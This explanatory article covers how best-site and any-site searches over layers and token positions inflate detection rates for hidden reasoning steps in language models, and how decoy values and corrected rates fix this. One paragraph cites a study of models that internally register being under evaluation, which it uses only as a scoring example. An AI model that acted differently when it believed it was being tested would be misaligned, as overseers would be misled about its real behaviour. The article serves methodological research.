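# How picking the best layer and token position inflates detection of intermediate reasoning steps, and how to correct for it

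## What it means to detect a reasoning step in a model's hidden states

Large language models often answer multi-step questions without writing down any of the steps. Given the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may produce "Austin" as the next word. It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Because the output is the same in both cases, researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, look for "Texas" among the numbers that the model produces on the way to its answer. They can look in many places, and how they combine the results strongly affects how often they report finding the step.

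A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It holds one vector per token, and every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. A token's vector after a given layer is a hidden state. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays the hidden states out as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell of this grid, a combination of layer and token position, is a site. The paper uses Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.

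The table below shows part of their grid for the Dallas question. Each cell contains the word in the model's vocabulary that the Jacobian lens, a decoding method explained later, ranks highest for that hidden state.

| Layer | "state" | "containing" | "Dallas" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | of | the | , | Austin |
| 30 | Pennsylvania | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
| 28 | Pennsylvania | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
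| 25 | of | Arizona | Dallas | Texas |
| 23 | Michigan | Florida | Dallas | Illinois |
| 21 | Illinois | Maryland | Dallas | Illinois |
| 19 | Illinois | county | Dallas | city |

Information in the grid moves only upwards and to the right, so the columns before "Dallas" cannot contain anything about Dallas. In the "Dallas" column, Texas is among the top five words from layer 6 and ranks first at layer 28. In the last column, Texas enters the top five at layer 23, three layers before Austin does.

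The question "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" is called a two-hop question because it chains two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) writes each fact as a triple (source, relation, target) and builds each question from two triples, where the target of the first is the source of the second. Here the triples are (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin), and the entity they share, Texas, is called the bridge entity. More generally, a reference solution is the sequence of steps that the researcher treats as the correct way to get from question to answer, and an intermediate value is the result of any step before the last. The intermediate values of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 are 21 and 42, and the only intermediate value in a two-hop question is the bridge entity.

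The researcher chooses the reference solution, and the model may reach the answer another way. Zahedi and colleagues also tested questions about the capital of the country containing a given city. In 77% of those items, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which is what a memorised shortcut would produce. Biran and colleagues try to remove such cases beforehand. They delete the source entity or the first relation from the question and drop the item if the model still answers correctly. For example, they would drop an item if the model completed "the spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono" when no song was named.

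### From a hidden state to a guess

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into a guess or a ranking of values. Three of the five readouts in common use are lenses, meaning they rank the model's whole vocabulary without any training on the intermediate values.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest. At the top of the network a model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation early. For the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ it computes

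$$p_{\ell,t} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \,\operatorname{norm}(h_{\ell,t})\big),$$

where norm is the model's own rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this form to follow the two hops through the layers of a small model. The method rests on the assumption, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts it in its comparison of lenses, that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer does. That is a fair approximation near the top of the network and a poor one lower down.

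The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues) corrects for the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer. It replaces $h_{\ell,t}$ with $W_\ell h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell$ before unembedding, where $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. A translation trained this way will tend to predict the answer instead of an intermediate step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip over unspoken intermediate steps.

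Their own alternative is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts from a causal question: if one nudges the hidden state at layer $\ell$, how do the final-layer vectors change, at this token and at all later ones? To first order a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix per layer,

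$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t,$$

and then rank tokens by $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t}))$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. The difference can be large in practice. On 25 questions about US states that Gemma answered correctly, Zahedi and colleagues found the state in the J-lens's top five at the city token from a median of layer 7, against layer 22 for the logit lens.

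Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, which uses the language model itself as the decoder. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run into a second run on a different prompt, designed to make the model describe what the hidden state encodes. Biran and colleagues use a prompt that lists a few names with a short description of each and ends in a placeholder "x". They replace the hidden state of "x" with the copied one and let the model continue the text. If it writes about John Lennon, they conclude that the copied hidden state encoded John Lennon. The method can recover names that span several tokens, and it found entities in early layers where the lens-style ranking did not place them near the top. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the model was not trained on such transplanted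 vectors, so the decoding may lose or distort some of what they contain.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict the intermediate value from hidden states, using examples where the value is known. The common linear version computes $\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(W h + b)$, with $W$ and $b$ learnt from those examples. A probe can detect values that are not encoded along any vocabulary direction. But some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the model computed, so probes need a control that lenses do not.

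### What counts as a hit

A readout produces a ranking, a text or a label, and the researcher has to choose a criterion for when that output counts as detecting the intermediate value. A readout that meets the criterion at a site is a hit. The strictest criterion for a lens is top-1, which requires the intermediate value to be the highest-ranked token in the vocabulary. Top-$k$ criteria accept any of the first $k$ places, and published values of $k$ include 3, 5, 10 and 100. With Patchscopes, a hit is a generated text about the right entity. For a probe, a hit is usually a correct prediction, so the share of items with a hit at a site is the probe's accuracy there.

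Lenses rank single tokens, but many names are longer. Some researchers, such as Zahedi and colleagues, use only values that are one token long. Others score only the first token of the name. Scoring the first token keeps more questions but makes the criterion looser, because different names can begin with the same token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If a lens ranks "photo" highly, we can't tell which of many words is meant.

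Even a strict hit shows only that the value is readable at a site. Finding out whether later layers use it requires intervening on the hidden state.

### Three ways to count

Suppose we have $N$ test items and a set $S$ of sites to search. Questions differ in length, so researchers match positions across items by role, for example "the last token of the city's name". Let $H_{i,m} = 1$ if the readout at site $m$ is a hit for the intermediate value of item $i$, and $0$ otherwise. The detection rate is the share of items whose intermediate value counts as found, and researchers commonly compute it in one of three ways.

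With a site fixed in advance, the researcher picks one site $m_0$ without looking at the test items and reports

$$D_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_{i,m_0}.$$

This number is the easiest to interpret, but it is also the hardest to obtain because picking a good $m_0$ requires prior knowledge or separate data.

The best-site rule computes the same average at every site and keeps the highest:

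$$D_{\text{best}} = \max_{m \in S} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_{i,m}.$$

One recent case comes from work on whether a model internally registers that it is under test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes a readout by an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states. The reported result comes from layer 48, which had the highest median score across four benchmarks, and the headline figure of 0.632 is the median across those four benchmarks. (The score is an AUC, for which 0.5 is chance level, and not a share of hits, but the maximum over layers enters in the same way.)

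Under the any-site rule an item counts as detected if there is a hit anywhere in the searched set, and the site may differ from item to item:

$$D_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{m \in S} H_{i,m}.$$

Gurnee and colleagues use a rule of this form to test whether a model can hold a concept in mind while copying out unrelated text. They count a trial as positive if the concept ranks first in the J-lens at any layer and position. Biran and colleagues fix the token position but search over layers and samples. They take the hidden state from every layer of the original run, insert it at every layer of the second run, and sample three texts each time. For a model with 32 layers, this produces roughly 3,000 texts per question, and one text about the bridge entity is enough to count as a detection. By this rule, they find the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of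 cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered the question correctly.

The two search rules differ only in where the maximum stands. In $D_{\text{best}}$ it is outside the average, so all items have to share one site. In $D_{\text{any}}$ it is inside, and every item gets its own. It follows that, for the same hits and any $m_0$ in $S$,

$$D_{\text{fixed}} \le D_{\text{best}} \le D_{\text{any}},$$

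and that enlarging $S$ can raise the last two but never lower them. The gap between $D_{\text{best}}$ and $D_{\text{any}}$ can have a respectable cause, namely that the model really does hold the value at different sites for different questions. It can also come from accidental hits scattered over the grid. The formula adds up both kinds, and nothing in the resulting number separates them.

### A published any-site rule

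In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compare what a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer, with what interpretability tools find in its hidden states. For two-hop questions, they test whether the model represents the bridge entity internally when it names that entity in writing. Their main tool is a linear probe. They also use the tuned lens, and count the bridge entity as internally present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer, either at the last token of the subject entity in the question or at the same token in the first written reasoning step. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so this criterion covers 64 sites per item.

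Hong and colleagues take the union over layers because the representation of the bridge entity peaks at different layers in different samples and models. This is plausible and consistent with other results. Their probes work best at layer 16 in one model, 18 in another and 22 in a third. Biran and colleagues found that the mean layer at which the bridge entity first appears ranges from about 5 in the Pythia models to 27 or later in LLaMA 3 70B. Using the same layer for all models would therefore miss many real cases, especially with a lens that tends to miss intermediate steps. But these differences only justify choosing a separate layer for each model. Choosing one for each sample would be justified only if the layer also varied between samples, and a search that does this will find such variation whether or not it is real, because accidental hits also fall on different layers in different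 samples.

Hong and colleagues report no null rate for the lens criterion, meaning the detection rate when the same search is run for a value that the question does not require. They do report that the lens and the probe agree on 86% to 92% of samples. But as they note, the probe is positive on only 11% to 21% of samples, so most of the agreement is on samples that both tools label negative. A readout that never detected anything would agree with the probe on 79% to 89% of samples. Together, these figures imply that the lens's detection rate is at most about 35%, so the criterion is far from being met on every sample. How many of its detections are accidental remains unknown. This matters for the paper's measure of faithfulness because, when a model names the bridge entity in writing, a false detection makes unfaithful reasoning appear faithful.

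The Dallas grid shows how a false hit can happen. Across all layers in the last four columns, the J-lens's top word is Texas in five cells, Illinois in eight and Arizona in nine. Many of these cells lie to the left of "Dallas", where the model has read "the capital of the state" but no city yet, and a careful search would exclude those columns. But Illinois is also the top word at the final token at layers 17, 21 and 23, before Texas is at layer 25. A researcher who believed that Dallas was in Illinois and applied an any-site rule with the strict top-1 criterion to that column alone would have recorded a detection.

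Such accidents can be rare. In the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the concept almost never reached first place when the prompt did not ask the model to think of it, even though the search covered every layer and position. The frequency depends on the readout, the criterion, the number of sites searched and the kind of value sought, so each study has to measure how often its own search would detect a wrong value.

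## How searching many sites raises the detection rate

Suppose a readout carries no information about an item's intermediate value and hits it only by chance, with probability $p$ at any one site. A study that reads a single site will then detect the value in a fraction $p$ of its items. A study that searches many sites will detect it more often, and how much more depends mainly on whether it uses the any-site rule or the best-site rule.

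### Chance hits under the any-site rule

Under the any-site rule, an item escapes detection only if all $M$ searched sites miss. One site misses with probability $1-p$. If the sites are independent of each other, these probabilities multiply, and all $M$ sites miss with probability $(1-p)^M$. The null rate is therefore

$$D_{\text{any}}^{\text{null}} = 1-(1-p)^M.$$

For small $p$, the null rate is close to $1-e^{-Mp}$, where $Mp$ is the expected number of chance hits per item. When $Mp$ is far below 1, the null rate is roughly $Mp$, so doubling the number of sites roughly doubles it. When $Mp$ reaches 3, the null rate is about 95%.

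The tuned-lens search by Hong and colleagues covers 64 sites and counts a token as detected if it ranks in the top 100 at any of them. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the lens ranked tokens at random, a given token would land in the top 100 at any one site with probability 100/128,000, or about 0.08%. The formula would then give a null rate of about 5% across the 64 sites, low enough that a researcher could largely ignore accidental hits.

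But a lens doesn't rank tokens at random. In a question about a country's capital, the names of both right and wrong countries tend to rank far above most of the vocabulary. Ni and Zou (2026) measured this effect in *Silent Dissent*. They read the J-lens at the last token of two-hop prompts, such as one asking for the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. As a control, they looked up the bridge entity of an unrelated question from the same category. In the layers they used for Qwen3.5-4B, this wrong entity was in the top 100 in 2% to 5% of cases, although 100 tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. With $p$ at 5%, a search of 64 independent sites would have a null rate of about 96%.

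The table below gives the null rate for several values of $p$ and three sizes of search, assuming independent sites.

| Chance hit rate per site | 2 sites | 64 sites | 320 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (random ranking, top 100) | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 27% | 80% |
| 2% | 4% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 96% | above 99.9% |

The 96% is not an estimate for the search by Hong and colleagues. Ni and Zou used a different lens and model, and they read only layers chosen because the bridge entity was easy to read there. Hong and colleagues' reported figures also imply that their lens's detection rate is at most about 35%, and it would be odd if wrong entities turned up more than twice as often as right ones. But even if $p$ is only 0.7% per site, the formula gives 36%, enough to account for all of their detections. Their linear probe has much less of this problem, because they fix one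 layer per model on validation data and check only two positions. Even a 5% chance rate per site would give it a null rate of just under 10%.

### Why the chance hit rate has to come from the readout itself

The value of $p$ depends on how readily the readout produces the kind of value the researcher is looking for, and the size of the vocabulary is a poor guide to it. The forum post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an extreme case, a lens whose top five contained only generic filler such as commas and spaces. Only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 held-out prompts. Under a top-5 criterion, the chance hit rate of such a lens is practically zero for a country name but very high for a comma. The post concludes that common tokens scored well on its metric whether or not the lens extracted anything.

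The rate also differs between sites. Gurnee and colleagues note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that J-lens readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Country names probably appear by accident less often there than in the layers where the lens starts to produce words related to the question. If site $m$ has its own rate $p_m$, the null rate becomes $1-\prod_m (1-p_m)$. If all the rates are small, using their average in the simpler formula gives nearly the same answer.

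Finally, under a top-$k$ criterion $p$ rises with $k$, and it can rise quickly. Ni and Zou report the hit rate for the right bridge entity minus the hit rate for a wrong one, which serves as a control. In a set of items where scripted peers had talked Qwen3.5-4B into a wrong answer, this difference is 0.85 with a top-100 criterion but only 0.70 with top-500. An entity in the top 100 is also in the top 500, so the hit rate for the right entity cannot have fallen, and the rate for the wrong one must have risen to at least about 15%. A strict criterion, however, can miss real hits. With top-10 the difference shrinks to 0.12, so most of the real hits in this case lie between ranks 10 and 100, and a researcher who wants to keep them has to accept more accidental ones.

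Ni and Zou average over layers fixed in advance instead of accepting a hit at any layer, so their own results don't have any-site inflation.

### Chance accuracy under the best-site rule

Under the best-site rule, scattered accidents do little harm, because they have to pile up at the same site over many items. At a site without any information, the number of hits among $N$ independent items follows a binomial distribution. The accuracy at that site has mean $p$ and standard deviation

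$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

Some sites will do better than $p$ by luck and others worse, and the best-site rule picks the luckiest. If $N$ is large enough for the accuracies to be roughly normal, and the sites are independent, the expected maximum is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{best}}^{\text{null}}\big] \approx p + z_M\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where $z_M$ is the expected largest value among $M$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws, 2.9 for 320 and 3.2 for 1,000.

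A probe that chooses between ten equally common values has a chance accuracy of 10%. If a researcher trains one at each of 320 sites, and no site carries information about the value, the best accuracy will still be above 10%. With 100 test items, the standard deviation of each probe's accuracy is 3 percentage points, and the expected accuracy at the best site is 10 + 2.9 × 3, or about 19%. (The binomial distribution is slightly skewed, and an exact calculation gives 19.6%.) A reader who compared this with the 10% expected from guessing might well conclude that the probe had detected an intermediate step. With 1,000 test items, the standard deviation is 0.95 points and the best site reaches about 13%.

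The inflation grows only slowly with the number of sites, which a short argument shows. Let $X_m$ be the amount by which the accuracy at site $m$ exceeds $p$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_m X_m]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max_m X_m}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_m}\big] = M e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and the last is the formula for a normal variable. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the bound tightest gives

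$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_m X_m\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}.$$

Searching 3,200 sites instead of 320 would raise $z_M$ from 2.9 to about 3.6. In the example with 100 items, that would add two percentage points to the detection rate.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive a bound of the same form for measuring how similar two networks are, where researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of networks whose layers contained only independent random numbers. The best match score still rose as they increased the layers per network from 2 to 128, and so the layer pairs from 4 to 16,384. The size of the effect in practice depends on the study. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that noise alone could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46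 at the best of 1,024 places in a model.

### What happens when the test set grows

In the best-site formula, the inflation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so using four times as many test items halves it. In the example with 10% chance accuracy and 320 sites, the best site reaches 19% with 100 items, 13% with 1,000 and 11% with 10,000. A researcher with enough test items can make the inflation negligible without correcting for it.

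The expected any-site null rate does not depend on the number of items, $N$, because each item has its own $M$ chances of an accidental hit. A larger test set does reduce the uncertainty around the estimate. With a null rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 items and 0.4 points for 10,000. A large study would therefore report an inflated rate with a very narrow confidence interval, which may make the rate look more trustworthy than it is.

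### Why neighbouring sites count for less

Sites in a transformer are not independent, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore hold similar vectors, and a lens often gives them similar rankings. In Qwen3.5-4B, Ni and Zou could read the right bridge entity in eight consecutive layers, from 23 to 30. Accidental hits can also persist across neighbouring layers. The three false hits for Illinois at the final token of the Dallas question all fall within seven layers, so it is more sensible to treat them as one accident than as three.

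When chance hits are correlated across sites, the expected number per item is still $Mp$, but the hits cluster, so some items receive several and more items receive none. Under the any-site rule, an item with four hits counts the same as an item with one. With 320 sites and a chance hit rate of 0.5% per site, we expect 1.6 hits per item. If the hits are independent, about 80% of items get at least one. If they always come in runs of four adjacent layers, we expect only 0.4 runs per item, and about 33% of items get at least one.

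A convenient way to express this is the effective number of sites, the number of independent sites that would produce the null rate the search really has. Setting $1-(1-p)^{M_{\text{eff}}}$ equal to that null rate and solving gives

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln\big(1-D_{\text{any}}^{\text{null}}\big)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

In the case with runs of four, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 80 instead of 320. Computing it requires the measured null rate, so it can't replace that measurement. It also depends on the readout, the criterion and the set of questions, so a value from one study can't be assumed to hold in another that changes any of these.

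The null rate also falls when some target values are more likely than others to be hit by chance. Suppose the readout often produces France and Germany but almost never Bhutan or Fiji. If half of the items have a chance hit rate of 1% per site and the other half have 0%, the average is still 0.5%. But about 96% of the items in the first half will get an accidental hit somewhere among the 320 sites, and none in the second half will. The null rate is therefore 48%, compared with 80% if every item had a 0.5% chance per site, even though the sites are independent for each item.

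The best-site rule is less sensitive to this. Gröger and colleagues point out that correlation between neighbouring layers also reduces its effective number of comparisons, but $z_M$ changes so slowly with that number that the effect is small. With 80 independent sites instead of 320, the expected best accuracy in the example with 100 items and 10% chance accuracy falls from about 19% to about 17%.

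### Extra spellings and complete chains

Accepting several forms of the same value also adds tries. For example, a search might accept "USA", "America" and "United States", each with or without a capital letter or a leading space. If a search accepts $a$ forms and each has the same small chance of an accidental hit, the exponent in the any-site formula becomes $aM$. With a random ranking, 64 sites and a top-100 criterion, accepting four forms instead of one raises the null rate from 5% to 18%. The true increase may be smaller, because the ranks of forms that differ only in a capital letter are probably correlated.

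The same thing happens when a search scores the parts of a name. Ni and Zou take the first token of each content word in an entity's name and keep the best rank among them, so "South Korea" gets two tries where "France" gets one. Some of the gap between their 2% to 5% and a random ranking must come from this. (They score the control entity in the same way, so the comparison between the two remains fair on average.)

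A researcher can also make accidental hits rarer by requiring the search to find all of a problem's intermediate values in the same item. If there are three values, each with an independent null rate of one third, the null rate for finding all three is 1/27, or about 4%. Requiring the right order lowers it further. In a word problem solved by 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, for example, 30 and 40 have to appear before 70. If each number appeared once at a random position, two of the six possible orders would qualify, which would lower the null rate to about 1%. The reduction is smaller if the numbers appear more than once, because the order is then easier to satisfy.

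Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ran a search of this kind in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They studied models that compute six hidden states in a row before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. For each arithmetic problem, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each of these positions and checked whether they contained a full reference solution, with each step's inputs appearing before its result. As a baseline, they ran the same check on five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. At least one of the five passed in 2% to 8% of cases, or roughly 0.4% to 1.7% for a single wrong solution if the five are independent. When the model had answered correctly, a correct solution passed in 65% to 93% of cases.

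These rates of 65% to 93% partly reflect extra chances to find a match. In the model with the highest rate, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the original reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The rate rose to 65% when they accepted any of several valid solutions (a median of five per problem), and to 93% when they also let numbers in the question serve as inputs. The baseline's five wrong solutions match the median of five correct ones well. The baseline is less fair when the question's numbers count as inputs, because correct solutions nearly always use those numbers and solutions taken from other problems rarely do. The true null rate under the loosest check is therefore probably above 8%, but it would have to be several times higher to explain these results.

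### An invented example

The rest of the discussion uses the following example, whose numbers are all invented. A researcher tests a model on 200 two-hop questions whose bridge entities come from a list of 50 countries. The model has 32 layers, and the researcher applies a lens at 10 token positions, which gives 320 sites. A site counts as a hit if the bridge country is among the lens's top five tokens. Averaged over sites and questions, the chance hit rate is 0.5% per site. That is more than a hundred times the rate for a random ranking, but the lens could reach it just by putting one country, picked at random from the 50, in its top five at a quarter of the sites. Using the any-site rule, the researcher reports a detection rate of 78%, or 156 of the 200 questions.

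With 320 independent sites, the formula predicts a null rate of $1-0.995^{320}$, about 80%. The observed rate differs from this by two points, less than the standard error of about three points for 200 questions, so at face value the search did no better than it would have with wrong countries. But the sites are not independent, so the formula probably overestimates the null rate. The table shows how the null rate depends on the effective number of sites.

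| Effective number of sites (invented example) | Null rate |
|---|---|
| 320 | 80% |
| 160 | 55% |
| 80 | 33% |
| 40 | 18% |

In the first row, the reported 78% is no evidence of a reasoning step, while in the last row accidental hits could explain only a small part of it. All four rows have the same number of sites and the same average chance hit rate. In principle, an average of 0.5% is compatible with any null rate from 0.5% to 100%. The null rate is lowest if all the accidental hits fall on the same few questions and highest if they are spread evenly across questions.

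The best-site rule would have left much less doubt. If each of the 320 sites has a chance hit rate of 0.5%, the site with the most chance hits will on average hit about five of the 200 questions, a detection rate of 2.4%. The researcher cannot calculate the null rate for the any-site figure from $p$ and $M$, and so has to measure it by running the same search for countries that the questions do not require.

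## Scoring wrong values with the same search

A decoy value is a wrong value of the same kind as the true one. To measure the null rate in the invented example, the researcher draws a few decoy countries for each question, say Peru, Norway and Kenya when the bridge entity is Spain. The researcher then looks for each decoy at the same 320 sites, with the same top-five criterion, and reports the detection rate $r$ for the true countries and the null rate $r_0$, the average detection rate for the decoys.

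Scoring wrong values with a lens takes almost no extra computation, because the lens has already ranked the whole vocabulary at every site and the researcher only needs to look up more words. For example, Hong and colleagues could measure the null rate of their 64-site search by looking up the first tokens of other questions' bridge entities in the rankings they already have.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example finds the decoys in 40% of cases. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of sites gives

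$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-0.40)}{\ln(1-0.005)} \approx 102.$$

So the 320 sites produce as many false detections as about 102 independent ones would. The 80% predicted for independent sites was twice the actual rate of false detections, and the reported 78% is well above what chance alone would produce.

The two searches can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Decoys need about as many accepted spellings as the true value, and if the search scores only the first token of the true value's name, it must do the same for decoys. A decoy must also be wrong for the item in question, which is harder to check when a problem has more than one valid solution.

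When a researcher draws several decoys for each item, the null rate is the average of the rates for the individual decoys. Drawing more decoys makes this average more precise but doesn't change what it estimates. If the researcher instead counts an item whenever any of five decoys turns up, the rate in the example rises to as much as $1-0.6^5$, or 92%. That is higher than the 78% for the true countries, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the search had found nothing. Counting any of five decoys is right only if the search also counts any of five correct values.

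### Correcting the detection rate

Let $s$ be the share of items in which the search finds the true value because the hidden states really encode it. In the remaining items the search can still hit the true value by accident. If it does so at the null rate, the observed rate is

$$r = s + (1-s)\,r_0,$$

and solving for $s$ gives the corrected rate

$$s = \frac{r-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

In the invented example, the corrected rate is (0.78 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 63%. About 127 of the 200 questions have a real detection, and about 29 of the 156 reported detections are accidents. Subtracting the null rate from the reported rate would give 38%, which is too low under this model because an accidental hit adds to the count only on questions without a real detection. With one decoy per question, the corrected rate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

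The formula assumes that chance hits are independent of real encoding, so that decoys turn up equally often in items with and without it. To see how much depends on this, let $a$ be the detection rate of decoys in the items that really encode the true value, and let $c$ be the chance hit rate in the other items, for decoys and true values alike. Then $r = s + (1-s)c$ and $r_0 = sa + (1-s)c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

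$$s = \frac{r-r_0}{1-a}.$$

The corrected rate is the special case $a = r_0$. But $a$ might be lower, because a strongly encoded country takes one of the five places at many sites and words related to it may take the others, which leaves less room for wrong countries. If $a = 0$, the real share in the example is 38%. $a$ might also be higher, for instance if the lens produces country names readily for some questions and hardly at all for others, since true and wrong countries would then turn up in the same questions. The real share can't exceed the observed 78%, so without the independence assumption we can only conclude from the two rates that it is between 38% and 78%.

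The assumption can be partially checked on the 44 questions where the search missed the true country, since the model presumably doesn't encode the country there in a form the lens can read. If the search also finds decoys in about 40% of those questions, the assumption looks reasonable.

### A p-value for each item

The corrected rate describes the whole test set and doesn't tell us which detections are real. For a single item, the researcher can compare the true value with its own decoys. Let $T_i(v)$ be the best rank that value $v$ reaches at any searched site in item $i$, where 1 is the top of the vocabulary. With the true value $v_i$ and $K$ decoys $d_1,\dots,d_K$,

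$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_i(d_k) \le T_i(v_i)\}}{K+1}.$$

If the hidden states carry no information about which value is right, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ values. The probability that $p_i$ is at most $\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The number of sites needs no separate correction, because every decoy is scored with the same search.

In the invented example, the researcher can use all 49 other countries as decoys. Suppose the true country reaches rank 2 at its best site and three of the decoys do at least as well. Then $p_i$ is 4/50, or 0.08, and this detection is weaker than the top-five criterion makes it look. The smallest possible $p_i$ is 1/50. With only five decoys it would be 1/6, so no single item could provide convincing evidence.

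Chance alone would place the true country first or second among the 50 in about eight of the 200 test questions. If it ranked that high in 90 questions, the search would clearly be detecting something beyond chance, although a few of the 90 would still be accidents.

These p-values are only valid if the true values are not easier to hit than the decoys for some unrelated reason. If France is the bridge entity of 20 questions and Bhutan of one, drawing decoys evenly from the list of countries would compare mostly famous true values, which the lens tends to produce anyway, with many obscure wrong ones. It is better to draw them from the other items in the test set, so that each country serves as a decoy about as often as it serves as a target. (Permutation tests, which shuffle the targets over the whole dataset, take this idea further.)

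### Which wrong values to use

The kind of decoy determines which explanations of a hit a low null rate rules out. The table uses two earlier examples, the question about the state containing Dallas and the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

| Decoy | Example | False explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vocabulary token | "lantern" | The search is so wide that it finds any word |
| Value from another item | California | The readout produces state names whenever a question is about states |
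| Plausible wrong answer | Oklahoma | The readout reflects the region or topic but not the particular state |
| Value named in the prompt | Dallas | The readout repeats words from the question |
| Wrong result from the item's own numbers | 17 + 7 = 24 | The readout shows assorted sums and products of the numbers given |

Random tokens are the weakest choice of wrong value because almost any readout passes the test. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, report that a J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. With such a lens, any number would easily outrank a random token such as "lantern", whether or not it was the correct result of the sum.

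Values from other items avoid this problem and are also the easiest to draw. Zahedi and colleagues used them as a control in their two-hop questions about US states. The wrong state never entered the top five of either lens at the city token, but at the last token it did so in up to 16% of items, depending on the layer. Accepting a hit at any layer would therefore give a null rate of at least 16% at the last token and zero at the city token, a difference that averaging over both positions would hide.

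Plausible wrong answers make the test harder. For a landmark in Barcelona, Portugal is a harder decoy than Mongolia because a lens that picked up only "southern Europe" would rank both Spain and Portugal highly. However, the model may really represent Portugal as a rival candidate. Some decoy hits would then be real detections, and the corrected rate would be too low, though for most purposes an underestimate is safer than an overestimate.

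Scoring a value that the prompt names tests whether the readout simply copies from the prompt. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that bridge entities remain decodable at the last token of multi-hop questions, whereas the subject entity, which the prompt names, rarely is, a pattern that copying can't explain. But the comparison only makes sense at positions some distance from the name. In the Dallas grid, the top word at the "Dallas" token is "Dallas" in most layers, which doesn't help determine whether "Texas" is there by accident.

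For arithmetic, the most demanding decoys are wrong results computed from the numbers in the problem. They are about the right size, and a model that combined the numbers at random would produce them as often as the correct results. Each decoy needs checking by hand, because it may be a valid step in another method. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, a model could multiply out the bracket and use both 4 × 2 = 8 and 17 × 2 = 34. Safer decoys would be 17 + 7 = 24 or 4 × 17 = 68.

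### Wrong solutions to arithmetic problems

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search found a correct solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and at least one of five decoys in 2% to 8%. They took the decoys from other problems with the same number of steps. This matching matters because shorter decoys would have been easier to find and longer ones harder. In the version of GPT-2 Small with the highest overall rate, the share of problems with a correct solution in the hidden states fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

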